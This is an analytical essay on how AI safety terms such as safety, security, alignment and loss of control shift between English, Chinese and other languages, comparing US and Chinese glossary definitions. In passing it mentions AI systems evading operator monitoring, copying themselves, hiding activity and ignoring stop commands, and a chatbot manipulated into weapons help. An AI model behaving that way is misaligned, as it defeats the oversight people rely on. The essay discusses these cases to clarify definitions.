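# Whether alignment concepts keep their meaning across languages and cultures

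## What would it mean for a term to keep its meaning in another language?

AI safety is the field that works to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. AI alignment is the part of it that tries to make those systems act on the intentions or values that people want them to serve. Researchers developed the vocabulary of both mostly in English. Legislators, diplomats, pollsters and the engineers who train language models now use it in many other languages, often through translation, and it is unclear how much of the original meaning survives.

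A small case from the UK illustrates the difficulty. On 14 February 2025, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute, the state body that studies the risks of advanced AI models, the AI Security Institute, which kept the same initials. In that day's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, officials linked the new name to risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, also said that the institute's work "won't change".

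English-speaking readers still treated the change from "safety" to "security" as significant. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, read the move as a turn towards defence and national security in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, worried in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that an institute devoted to harms with a clear perpetrator would neglect systems that go wrong without an attacker.

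In Chinese, the usual word for both "safety" and "security" is *anquan* (安全). A translator who uses it for both names writes the same name twice, so readers can't see the event that provoked these comments. Xingyu Zhao, of the School of Cyber Science and Engineering at Wuhan University, opens *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same", 2026) with this example and proposes that Chinese engineers use a separate word for "security".

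### What the English words mean

A translation can only keep a meaning that the original has, and the English terms are less settled than their frequent use suggests.

"Alignment" has a narrow and a broad sense. BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment?*, an introductory text, defines it narrowly as getting AI systems to do what we intend, and treats the question of which intentions are good as a separate problem for moral philosophy. Other writers use the word more broadly to mean agreement with human values. A system that faithfully carries out a cruel instruction is aligned in the narrow sense but not in the broad one.

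"Values" are what a person or group holds to be good or worth pursuing. English speakers use the word for moral principles, for the priorities of a whole culture, and sometimes for little more than preferences. As BlueDot Impact points out, people have argued for millennia over what "good" means and have conflicting interests, so "human values" does not refer to any agreed list.

The disagreement over "control" is sharper. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), engineers usually mean the process of regulating a running system to get a desired outcome. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers who discuss loss of control at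 length seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a town could lose control because AI has disrupted its food supply, even if somebody could switch off every AI system involved.

Even English-speaking authors disagree about whether control and alignment are separate problems. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, treats them as separate and ranks losing control of a misaligned superintelligent system as the worst failure, keeping control of a misaligned one as the second worst, and losing control of an aligned one as the least bad. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, as Chin and colleagues summarise him, treats the control problem as the difficulty of getting capable systems to act according to human intentions and interests, which is close to what others call alignment.

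"Risk", finally, has a technical sense in engineering standards. Zhao cites ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards, which treats risk as a combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. In ordinary English "a risk" is often just a danger, as in a list of AI risks. Speakers disagree about which dangers belong on such a list and how large they are. For example, some experts behind the *International AI Safety Report* find loss of control implausible, some find it likely, and others fall in between.

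A Chinese or Portuguese term may match one English author's usage but not another's. Two English speakers might misunderstand each other just as badly, so it is worth checking for this before blaming a misunderstanding on the difference in language.

### Four kinds of shift

A term is a word or phrase in one language, and a concept is what people use it to think and talk about. A conception is one particular understanding of a concept that people share. These definitions help separate four things that can happen to a term in translation. The four do not include plain errors, which a better translator would avoid. In 2017, for instance, Facebook's machine translation turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him.

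Languages commonly use one word for two concepts, and this is usually harmless. The Hungarian word *hét* means both "seven" and "week", but the rest of the sentence makes clear which is meant. The word becomes ambiguous when both meanings fit the context. The case that matters most for AI is the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", since either meaning fits in the name of an institute that studies dangers from AI.

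"AI assurance" is an English umbrella term for the testing, auditing, certification and argument people use to establish and communicate that an AI system deserves trust. Zhao knows of no accepted Chinese equivalent, in the national standard for AI terminology or elsewhere, and uses *AI baozhang* (AI 保障) as a stopgap. Chinese engineers can do all of these things but lack a common term for them.

People can share a concept but hold different conceptions of it. *Global AI Ethics* (Hagerty and Rubinov, 2019), a review of more than 800 academic works on the social effects of AI and related technologies, gives privacy as an example. Hagerty and Rubinov write that Americans tend to grow up with the idea that privacy is a right of the individual, while someone raised in China is more likely to have absorbed a notion of privacy that pertains to the family. Both are talking about keeping something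 from outsiders, and they can agree on many cases, but they will disagree about, say, a parent who reads a teenager's messages. Hagerty and Rubinov warn against sentences of the form "the Chinese believe this" and note that attitudes to privacy in China have been changing, so the contrast describes a tendency at one time. Nor does the difference have to come from language, since two English speakers can hold different conceptions of privacy, just as the writers cited above do of control.

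**A term can keep its meaning in another language but differ in connotation or legal force.** Facebook's "like" button became *curtir* in Brazilian Portuguese, a verb closer to "enjoy". Hagerty and Rubinov describe how this affected an indigenous collective in the state of Mato Grosso do Sul that the anthropologists Rodrigo Ochigame and James Holston had studied. The collective was trying to recover land from agribusiness companies, and it posted videos of attacks by private militias and photographs of murdered activists' funerals on Facebook. Many users thought the posts were important but were reluctant to "enjoy" them. Facebook's filtering algorithm treated the missing clicks as a sign of unpopularity and showed the posts to fewer people.

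*Curtir* is a defensible translation of "like", and the button did the same thing in both languages. It is hard to say how much of the damage came from the Portuguese verb, because Hagerty and Rubinov do not compare these users with English speakers, who may also hesitate to "like" a post about a funeral.

Terms can likewise differ in legal force. Americans discussing the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main law on personal data, talk about "privacy", while Europeans talk about "data protection". The terms overlap a great deal in everyday use, but a lawyer cannot swap one for the other, because EU law lists the protection of personal data as a separate right from respect for private life. Hagerty and Rubinov also see different cultural conceptions behind the two terms, so a single example can involve more than one kind of difference.

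### Three tests of equivalence

Translation equivalence is the degree to which a translated term applies to the same cases and supports the same inferences as the original. There are three practical ways to assess it.

One way to test whether a term keeps its meaning is to ask competent speakers of both languages which situations on a list their word for it covers. For example, the list might include a medical chatbot that recommends a wrong dose because of a design flaw, and a thief who copies an AI model's files. An English-speaking engineer would call the first a safety problem and the second a security problem, while a Chinese engineer could call both a problem of *anquan*. The Chinese word therefore fails as a translation of "safety" alone, though it works well for "safety or security".

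Terms that cover the same cases can still lead people to different conclusions, so inferences need a separate test. When the British institute changed its name, readers of English concluded that it would focus more on crime and espionage and less on bias. Someone who reads the names in Chinese sees *anquan* in both and has no reason to draw that conclusion. Inferences can also show that people understand a concept differently. Two people may agree that an operator who can halt an AI system at any moment controls that system. If one follows the *International AI Safety Report*, they can infer that no loss of control has occurred. If the other follows Chin and colleagues, they will first want to know whether the operator still achieves their goals.

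The last test is whether people who are alike in the relevant respects give similar answers to a question and its translation. The ideal subjects are bilingual people who answer in both languages on different occasions. Survey statisticians call the formal version of this requirement measurement invariance. This test is the most sensitive of the three to connotation, because a person can understand *curtir* and still not press the button.

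It is also the easiest to misread, because speakers of different languages usually differ in many other ways. Hagerty and Rubinov describe a doctor in California who wanted to know which cultural beliefs were keeping a Mexican immigrant from bringing his HIV-positive son to the clinic. In fact, the father drove a bus for low pay and could not afford to miss work.

The order of the tests matters when people give different answers. If they apply the term to different cases, the difference may lie in the words alone. If they apply it to the same cases but draw different inferences from it, they understand a shared concept differently. Different answers are only good evidence of a real disagreement about what is important if both the cases and the inferences match and the people are otherwise comparable.

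### What large comparisons of word meaning have found

Nobody can run these tests by hand on a whole vocabulary, so linguists and psychologists have used computers to compare how words are used in large bodies of text. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compares words for 1,010 everyday concepts in 41 languages from 10 language families. ("Alignment" in the title means the match between word meanings, not AI alignment.) The study treats two words as equivalent to the extent that speakers use them in the same contexts.

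Their method starts from word embeddings: lists of numbers, calculated here from each language's Wikipedia, that come out similar for words that keep similar company. To compare English "beautiful" with French *beau*, the program finds the 100 words closest to "beautiful" in English and records how close each one is. It then looks up the French translations of those neighbours and records how close each of them is to *beau*. "Colourful", for example, has a similarity of 0.55 to "beautiful", but *multicolore* has only 0.22 to *beau*. The correlation between the two lists gives a score for the direction from English to French. The program repeats the procedure starting from French, and the final score *a* is the average of the two correlations:

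*a* = ½ (*r*<sub>English→French</sub> + *r*<sub>French→English</sub>)

A score of 1 would mean that the two words' relations to their neighbours are exactly proportionate, and a score near 0 would mean that those relations have nothing in common.

Words for numbers, times and close relatives scored highest, with averages between 0.49 and 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "sad" 0.32, "water" 0.28 and "feather" 0.12. As a benchmark, Thompson and colleagues compared English with English, using two different collections of text, and the average score was 0.53. Much of the apparent gap between languages therefore also appears within one language when measured by this method.

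The scores correlated modestly with human ratings of how similar the words in each pair are, both for 201 Dutch–English pairs (*r* = 0.33) and for 192 Japanese–English pairs (*r* = 0.29). The Dutch–English correlation rose to 0.60 when the researchers averaged over whole domains, such as animals or food, so the ranking of domains deserves more trust than the score of any one word.

Thompson and colleagues compared 39 societies on 92 non-linguistic traits, such as how people get their food and organise marriage, and found that word meanings matched better between the languages of similar societies. This held after they allowed for geographical distance and common ancestry. Random noise in the method would not produce such a correlation. Culture, history and geography together accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation between languages.

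Emotion words are closer to the vocabulary of ethics. The psychologist Joshua Jackson and colleagues compared them in 2,474 spoken languages (Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, *The Meaning of Emotion*, 2019). They relied on colexification, where one word expresses two related concepts, as *anquan* does. If many languages in a family use one word for two emotions, speakers probably regard those emotions as similar. The resulting networks of emotion words differed between language families, so words for "anger" and "fear" were not linked to quite the same emotions everywhere. But in every family the networks separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, and agitated states from calm ones.

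Colexification can cover thousands of languages, including many with little or no Wikipedia text, but it is coarse because dictionaries list a word's senses without showing how often people use each one. Thompson and colleagues' context-based measure explained 6.5 times as much of the variance in the Dutch–English ratings as the measure they built from colexification, which also showed no significant link with culture.

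Neither project looked at words like "alignment" or "control", and the evidence conflicts on the question that would matter most for them, which is whether concrete words match better across languages than abstract ones. Thompson and colleagues found no relation between a word's concreteness and how well it matches. Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found a strong one. They compared 35 languages using Wikipedia and, as a check, essays that 38,500 learners had written in English for a language examination. When they sorted words into ten bands by concreteness, similarity across languages rose with concreteness in both collections (*r* = 0.82 for Wikipedia, 0.78 for the essays). By this account, the meanings of "food" and "body" are more similar across languages than those of "injustice" and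 "democracy".

Lewis and colleagues attribute the conflict to sampling. They drew 10,000 words at random and compared every word with every other, while the earlier team had chosen about a thousand from set domains and looked only at near neighbours. The later design suits abstract words better, since "democracy" may well differ from its translations in its distant associations. Still, a correlation across ten bands makes the pattern look tidier than it is for individual words, and Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that concreteness explains only part of the variation. It is reasonable to expect the abstract terms of AI safety to vary more than the names of foods, but these studies cannot establish how much more.

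The learners all wrote their essays in English, on the same set of topics, but their first languages still left a trace in the associations between words. The trace was fainter in essays with high marks, but it was still there. Holding an international meeting in English may therefore reduce differences of meaning without removing them.

These scores mainly reflect inferences and associations. English "dog" and French *chien* apply to the same animals even if their neighbours in Wikipedia differ. A low score is a reason to test a pair of terms on actual cases, but it is far from proof that the translation is wrong.

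### Why a missing word is not a missing thought

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that translation is indeterminate, which seems to threaten the idea that a term can keep its meaning in another language. He imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language, one of whom says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "momentary stage of a rabbit", because whenever one of these is present, so are the others. Asking more questions does not settle which is right, because the linguist can preserve any of these readings by adjusting the translation of other words, such as "same". Quine concluded that two translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still contradict each other, with no further fact to make one of them right.

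Philosophers still dispute that conclusion, but even if it holds, it does no harm to negotiators. The rival manuals fit all the same behaviour, so choosing one over the other would never make a conversation go wrong. Quine's argument also applies equally to two speakers of English. The trouble with *anquan* is different because people can notice it, describe it and do something about it. Lewis and colleagues make a similar distinction, arguing that the obstacle to literal translation is the different associations words have, not uncertainty about what the words refer to.

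Linguistic relativity is the idea that the language people speak influences how they think. Benjamin Lee Whorf, the American linguist most associated with it, held that we owe our categories to linguistic systems rather than simply finding them in the world. In a strong form of the idea, speakers cannot think what their language has no word for. This is hard to reconcile with ordinary experience, because people often learn new concepts and then coin or borrow words for them, as English speakers did with "kangaroo" and "fjord". In the weak form, having a word for a distinction only makes it easier to notice, remember and pass on.

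Zhao explicitly adopts the weak form, and the article is itself good evidence against the strong form, since it explains the difference between safety and security at length in Chinese. Zhao writes that Chinese researchers know the difference but have to explain it afresh each time, because it has no fixed place in titles, keywords, course outlines or review checklists. A missing word makes the distinction harder to express, so people will sometimes leave it out.

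When a language has no word for a concept, a phrase can nearly always express it if there is room. A treaty or technical standard has room for a definition, but a website button or the name of an institute does not.

Whoever writes the phrase also has to decide what it should include. The Scottish Sensory Centre's *BSL AI Glossary*, which explains technical terms in British Sign Language, defines AI alignment as a process that keeps an AI system's behaviour consistent with human goals, values and safety requirements. This is considerably broader than BlueDot Impact's sense of doing what we intend. A deaf student who learns the term from the glossary and a hearing student who learns it from BlueDot Impact therefore learn different concepts of alignment, and that difference already existed in English before translation.

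## What is lost when one word covers both safety and security?

Engineers treat safety and security as separate properties of a system and often assign them to different specialists. Zhao borrows a short version of the distinction from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby: safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, while security concerns the harm that threats in its surroundings may do to the system.

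Chinese uses *anquan* (安全) for both safety and security. How much this matters depends on how different the two kinds of work are and whether Chinese engineers have other ways to tell them apart.

### How the two kinds of work differ

Safety engineers start from hazards, which can arise without an attacker. A part may wear out, a sensor may perform badly in fog, a nurse may press the wrong button, or a company may skip its maintenance checks. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers ask what would happen if each component failed. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Their evidence includes failure rates and the proportion of faults the system detects by itself. They bring it together in a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is tolerable.

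Security engineers start by identifying assets, such as personal data or a factory's control software, and the people who might want to steal, alter or disable them. They model the threats, draw "attack trees" that map the routes to an attacker's goal, and have testers try to break in. They then need evidence that their controls block those routes, that known vulnerabilities are fixed, and that the data stay confidential, accurate and available.

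Evidence that a system is safe can be nearly worthless as evidence that it is secure. A valve that failed once in 10,000 hours last year will probably do about as well next year, because wear does not adapt to the engineers' precautions. But an attacker will look for the one case that the tests left out.

The simple distinction between safety and security works less well for AI than for older machinery. Suppose a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent. This looks like a safety problem because the harm runs from the system to its surroundings, but also like a security problem because it takes a malicious person to bring it about. Zhao lists resistance to misuse under AI security but also says that safety engineers must consider foreseeable misuse. An AI model that evades its operators' monitoring is also hard to classify, since safety engineers traditionally assume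 that the source of danger has no goals of its own. English speakers have both words but don't agree on which one covers these cases, which is partly why they argued over the British institute's new name.

### Where Chinese keeps the two apart

Chinese has settled compounds for many branches of safety and security. Functional safety, which deals with failures in electrical and electronic control systems, is *gongneng anquan* (功能安全). Information security is *xinxi anquan* (信息安全) and cybersecurity is *wangluo anquan* (网络安全). In a January 2026 report on AI governance, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, uses such compounds to explain that AI *anquan* is harder to test than traditional network *anquan* or data *anquan*. Readers can follow this comparison even though Chinese uses the same root word for safety and security.

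A writer who wants a general Chinese word for safety cannot use *gongneng anquan* ("functional safety"), which is too narrow, and *xitong anquan* ("system *anquan*") could mean either system safety or system security. Phrases that relate the two properties are the hardest to translate. English-speaking engineers use "security-informed safety" for the practice of taking attacks into account in a safety case. Zhao points out that the usual Chinese words turn this into something like "*anquan*-informed *anquan*". The compounds are not entirely consistent either, since three Chinese vehicle standards use *xinxi anquan* ("information security") in their Chinese titles and "cybersecurity" in their English ones.

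### French, German, Spanish and Russian

Like the Chinese word, German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad* and Russian *bezopasnost* (безопасность) cover both safety and security in ordinary use. French has two words, *sécurité* and *sûreté*, but different industries use them in opposite ways. In French nuclear regulation, *sûreté* means the prevention of accidents. In the International Civil Aviation Organization's French documents, *sécurité* means the prevention of accidents, and *sûreté* means protection against hijacking and other unlawful interference.

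| Language | Nuclear safety | Nuclear security | Aviation safety | Aviation security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | *sûreté nucléaire* | *sécurité nucléaire* | *sécurité de l'aviation* | *sûreté de l'aviation* |
| German | *nukleare Sicherheit* | *nukleare Sicherung* | *Flugsicherheit* | *Luftsicherheit* |
| Spanish | *seguridad nuclear tecnológica* | *seguridad física nuclear* | *seguridad operacional* | *seguridad de la aviación* |
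| Russian | *yadernaya bezopasnost* | *fizicheskaya yadernaya bezopasnost* | *bezopasnost poletov* | *aviatsionnaya bezopasnost* |
| Chinese | *he anquan* (核安全) | *he anbao* (核安保) | *hangkong anquan* (航空安全) | *hangkong baoan* (航空保安) |

Even in French nuclear terminology, *sécurité nucléaire* has two meanings. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses it for protection against theft, sabotage and similar acts. Article L591-1 of the French environmental code defines it more broadly to include *sûreté nucléaire*, radiation protection, the prevention of malicious acts and civil protection after an accident. Translating the French legal term as "nuclear security" therefore makes it sound much narrower than it is.

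Official French texts on AI tend to use the everyday word, *sécurité*. Canada's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024, is called the *Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* in French. The term "safety component" in the EU's AI Act is *composant de sécurité* in French, *Sicherheitsbauteil* in German and *componente de seguridad* in Spanish. The ambiguity causes little trouble there because legislators defined the term by the danger a failure would pose to people or property, and used a separate word for cybersecurity.

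Specialists in nuclear power and aviation have distinguished safety from security whenever they needed to, usually by adding an adjective to a word that covers both. AI is a younger field, and most of these languages have no equally settled pair of terms for it.

### The case for *anbao*

Zhao proposes that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保) for security, adding the suffix *-xing* (性) when they mean the property rather than the field. Chinese speakers already use *anbao* for the protection of people and premises. Zhao cites a liaison arrangement between the Chinese embassy in Peru, the Peruvian police and an association of Chinese companies there. The nuclear industry is a closer precedent, since China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center has *anbao* in its name. But usage there is not uniform, as Chinese officials called the Nuclear Security Summits of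 2010 to 2016 *he anquan* summits.

Other candidates seem worse to Zhao. *Anfang* (安防) makes people think of burglar alarms and surveillance cameras, which is a poor fit for cryptography. *Baomixing* (保密性) means only confidentiality, so it leaves out attacks that alter data or shut a service down.

The proposal doesn't require renaming any law or standard. An author would cite the Cybersecurity Law by its official title, which uses *wangluo anquan*, and then explain that the article calls the subject *wangluo anbao*. Zhao also asks authors to give the English word in brackets at first use, and to avoid *anquan* on its own in the title or keywords of a paper about attacks.

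The main argument for the change concerns a self-driving car. Its developers write a safety case claiming that they have measures against every hazardous situation they have identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on the car's wireless software updates and installs one that changes a perception threshold, such as how confident the software must be before it treats a shape as a pedestrian. The developers' claim no longer holds, even though no part has broken and their hazard analysis may have been careful. Engineers call a consideration that undermines a claim in this way a "defeater".

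Zhao worries about the people who review the safety case. If their papers describe everything as an *anquan* problem, they may ask only whether the hazard analysis was complete and never ask for a threat model, evidence that the signature check works, or controls on the software supply chain.

### Objections to a new word

The objection Zhao considers strongest is that the old usage is too well established in laws, textbooks, university subjects and professional qualifications to change. Zhao replies that new papers and courses can start using *anbao* beside the official names, and that entrenchment makes the problem more urgent, because people reading a requirements template or a database field can't clear up an ambiguity as they could in conversation. This is a good reply, but Zhao does not consider the confusion the transition would cause. For years, readers would see *wangluo anquan*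 and *wangluo anbao* used for the same thing, and some would reasonably look for a difference between them.

Another objection is that *anbao* brings to mind security guards rather than computing. Zhao accepts this but points out that "firewall", "sandbox" and "cloud" also came from outside computing. The association may even help, because attacks on vehicles and power stations are matters of public protection.

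Engineers need to distinguish safety from security even though the two properties strongly affect each other. Zhao compares them to causes, symptoms and treatments in medicine, which are closely connected but still need separate names. To study how an attack could cause an accident, engineers have to be able to describe each separately.

### What the single word gets right

That last objection deserves more weight than Zhao gives it. Zhao acknowledges that a cyberattack can make a train's brakes fail or a medical device give the wrong dose. Safety measures can also weaken security, such as when engineers add an emergency maintenance password that gives attackers a new way in. A manager who asks for a car to be *anquan* is asking for protection against both faults and attackers, which is what the passengers want.

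English has separate words for safety and security, but English-speaking safety engineers have still needed reminders to consider attacks. In 2013, Bloomfield and two colleagues published a paper on safety cases with the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe" in its title. The UK's National Protective Security Authority later issued guidance explaining that a safety case is incomplete if it leaves out the effects of security.

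Zhao also cites Nikita Johnson and Tim Kelly, who argue that the two professions are hard to coordinate partly because their processes, language and outlook differ. They recommend that each profession keep its own procedures and exchange information with the other at agreed points. Separate words suit this arrangement, but they could encourage a safety reviewer to assume that the forged update is somebody else's job.

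### Would a second word improve risk assessment?

Zhao's claim that the shared word can mislead risk assessment is plausible but untested. The reviewers in the car example are hypothetical, and Zhao reports no experiment and no real review that went wrong for this reason. China already has separate standards for the functional safety of vehicles and the information security of their gateways, so a second team might notice the missing threat model whatever word the first team uses. German engineers have also worked for decades with one everyday word for both ideas, and Zhao offers no evidence that they miss more attacks than British engineers.

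An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would recruit Chinese engineers who review safety cases and randomly give each of them one of three versions of the same file:

- The first version uses *anquan* throughout.
- The second uses *anquan* for safety and *anbao* for security, with a short definition of each.
- The third keeps *anquan* for both but includes the same definitions and puts "safety" or "security" in brackets after the word.

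The researchers would plant several gaps in the file. Some would be ordinary hazards that the developers had failed to analyse, and others would be attacks like the forged update. Each reviewer would list the further evidence they wanted. Markers who did not know which version a reviewer had read would then count the gaps each reviewer had found.

If Zhao is right, readers of the second version should ask for a threat model more often than readers of the first. If readers of the third version ask as often as readers of the second, the improvement comes from the reminder, and Chinese engineers could manage without a new word. The markers would also need to count the ordinary hazards that reviewers identify, because reviewers who pay more attention to attacks might pay less attention to those hazards. Some of the files should also go to pairs of teams, one responsible for safety and the other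 for security, to see whether separate words lead each team to leave the forged update to the other.

If 40 per cent of reviewers notice the missing threat model with the old wording and 60 per cent with the new, the researchers would need only about 100 reviewers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They could also run the test in English, replacing both "safety" and "security" with "protection", to see whether merging the terms hinders reviewers who are used to having two.

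Without such a test, the main argument for *anbao* is that it would make writing clearer. An engineer searching for papers on AI security in Chinese will also find papers on AI safety, and "*anquan*-informed *anquan*" is obviously a bad phrase. Those are good enough reasons to try the new word, but they do not establish that Chinese engineers are missing risks.

### How translators choose an English word

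The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so translators into English have to make a choice that the Chinese author could leave open. In February 2024, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published requirements for generative AI services, which it called "security requirements" in its own English title. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the document as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A translator's note explains that the Chinese authors mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. The translator still used "security risks" for a passage on malware and on biological and chemical weapons. The Chinese title of the later national standard contains *anquan* twice, and CSET translated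 the first instance as "cybersecurity" and the second as "safety".

*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American institutes, mostly renders *anquan* as "safety/security" in translated source titles. This is accurate but leaves the reader to work out which is meant. The survey also cites the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who says Communist Party officials have historically used a phrase about making AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" mainly to mean national security and sovereign control over the technology. *Anquan* therefore also has a political sense, which Zhao's division between accidents and attacks does not capture.

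Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge in December 2024 that illustrates all these difficulties. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, notes that the pledge came out in both Chinese and English. The Chinese title, *Rengong zhineng anquan chengnuo* (人工智能安全承诺), contains *anquan* once, and the English title, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), has only "safety". The companies promise "safety and security testing" for their models, but only "security" for their training data and infrastructure.

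Most of these choices follow the engineering distinction, since the promises about data and infrastructure involve encryption, access controls and simulated break-ins. But the choices changed in July 2025, when Chinese organisations issued an expanded version with the Chinese and English side by side. Its first commitment contains *anquan* six times, and the English has both "safety" and "security" every time. In the 2024 English text of the same commitment, four of the six corresponding phrases have only "safety". A reader comparing the two English versions might conclude that the companies had taken on new security duties, when the translators may just have become more cautious.

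The English titles are a poor guide to what companies promised. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compares the Chinese pledge with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which mostly Western companies made in Seoul in May 2024, and finds that the Chinese pledge has fuller requirements for data and infrastructure security. The companies in Seoul also promised to invest in cybersecurity to protect their unreleased models, although the title of their commitments mentions only safety, so the breadth of *anquan* may not explain the difference.

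The phrase "security risks" in the sixth commitment of the 2024 pledge could mislead an English reader more seriously. The companies promise to assess these risks in new applications, and their examples are bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. Most English-speaking engineers would call these safety risks. A reader who takes "security" literally could infer that the companies see an uncontrollable agent mainly as something for attackers to exploit, but *anquan* would not support that inference.

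## Do "control" and "loss of control" draw the same line across languages?

American and Chinese specialists both warn that people could lose control of advanced AI systems. Experts from the two countries, who meet in unofficial talks on AI and national security, have written parallel glossaries that each include an entry on "loss of control," so the two meanings can be compared. Brookings (2024), a research institute in Washington, hosts the American glossary. The Chinese entry, available in Chinese and English, appears in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Li Qiang, who directs the Military Law Institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the entry.

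Li dated the entry 28 December 2025, and Tsinghua CISS published it on 20 January 2026. Brookings added one term, very probably this one, to its own glossary the same day. Neither entry is official policy, and a single scholar wrote the Chinese one.

Li reports that Chinese literature had no established definition of loss of control for AI, but Chinese researchers had discussed the danger. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, listed the uncontrollability of an AI's "autonomous consciousness" as one of three sources of risk from artificial general intelligence, a future AI far more capable and versatile than traditional systems. English usage is not settled either. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed definitions from AI and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then proposed its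 own scale, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control.

### The two definitions, clause by clause

The American experts define loss of control as "a context in which humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". They add that this can result from misalignment, or from a system's ability to deceive people, improve itself or copy itself.

Under Li's definition, people have lost control if the system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives" or if they cannot exercise "effective oversight and intervention" over its operation.

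The first part makes the biggest difference. The American experts treat misalignment as one possible cause of losing control, so a system can pursue the wrong objective and still be under control, whereas Li counts pursuing the wrong objective as loss of control in itself. The legal paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* treats keeping control of a misaligned system as a real possibility, which Li's definition rules out.

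Li's definition is this broad because it starts from everyday Chinese. The entry takes "control" to mean being in charge of something and keeping it within limits, and treats anything short of that as loss of control. The Chinese word, *shikong* (失控), can describe either a thing that no longer behaves as it should or the people who can no longer manage it. English speakers tend to use separate phrases for these, as when a fire is "out of control" or a driver suffers a "loss of control". Part of the difference between the definitions may therefore come from the words. But the language did not force Li's choice, since many malfunctions would also count as a loss of control under the broad definition that Chin and colleagues wrote in English.

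In the first part, the Chinese word translated as "intended" is *yuqi* (预期), which can also mean "expected". The entry's English version translates it that way a page earlier, in a passage about things failing to develop in an expected direction. The meanings differ because a system can surprise its owners while doing exactly what they wanted, as when a chess program wins with a move nobody foresaw. "Intended" is the better translation here because the definition mentions objectives, but a reader of the Chinese could reasonably give surprise more weight.

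The "or" in the American definition is ambiguous. "Unable to direct or oversee" would normally mean that people can do neither, just as someone who is unable to read or write can do neither, but a lawyer could argue that losing one of the two abilities is enough. Li's "effective" sets a higher standard for oversight. An operator who watches a system on a screen but always reacts too late is overseeing it in some sense, though not effectively.

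Neither definition specifies how long the situation must last or how much harm it must cause. If an enemy jams a drone's radio link for five minutes, the operators can neither direct nor oversee the drone, so this fits the American wording. The list of causes in that definition begins with "including", so it does not rule out jamming.

### Three test cases

The first test of equivalence is whether two terms apply to the same cases. Neither glossary works through examples, so the verdicts below are interpretations of the wording, not the experts' own judgments.

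In the first case, a warehouse robot with a faulty sensor keeps putting boxes on the wrong shelf, but its operator can see this and the stop button works. In the second, a hospital's purchasing program carries out every instruction, including an instruction to stop, but it makes thousands of decisions an hour and leaves no record that anyone can follow. In the third, a chatbot helps a terrorist group design a biological weapon. The company that runs the chatbot can read its conversations and switch it off, but does not notice in time.

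| Case | US definition: loss of control? | Chinese definition: loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty robot with a working stop button | No, because its operator can still oversee and stop it | Yes, because it does not follow its intended objective |
| Obedient program that nobody can monitor | Probably not, because people can still direct it | Yes, because effective oversight is missing |
| Chatbot whose knowledge helps terrorists | No, because the company can still direct and oversee it | Yes, as loss of control over weapons knowledge |

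The two definitions lead to different verdicts in all three cases, but the first two American verdicts depend on how "or" is read. If losing either ability is enough, the hospital has lost control of its purchasing program because it cannot oversee the program. The operator has arguably lost control of the robot too, since it ignores directions about shelves. The two definitions would then clearly differ only in the third case. The American experts could settle this by adding a sentence that says whether losing one ability is enough.

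Both definitions cover the case that worries people most, a system that copies itself to other computers, hides what it is doing and ignores every command to stop. They differ in how many lesser failures they include. This would matter if two governments promised to tell each other about every loss of control. A Chinese official using Li's definition might report a faulty warehouse robot, and an American reader might think the report was about a runaway AI.

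### When knowledge gets out of control

Under the general definition, Li lists two kinds of loss of control. One is "behavioural" loss of control, in which an AI agent leaves its planned course and causes unpredictable physical consequences. This is narrower than the general definition because it excludes cases with no physical effect, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice. The other is loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and over the ability to make and use them.

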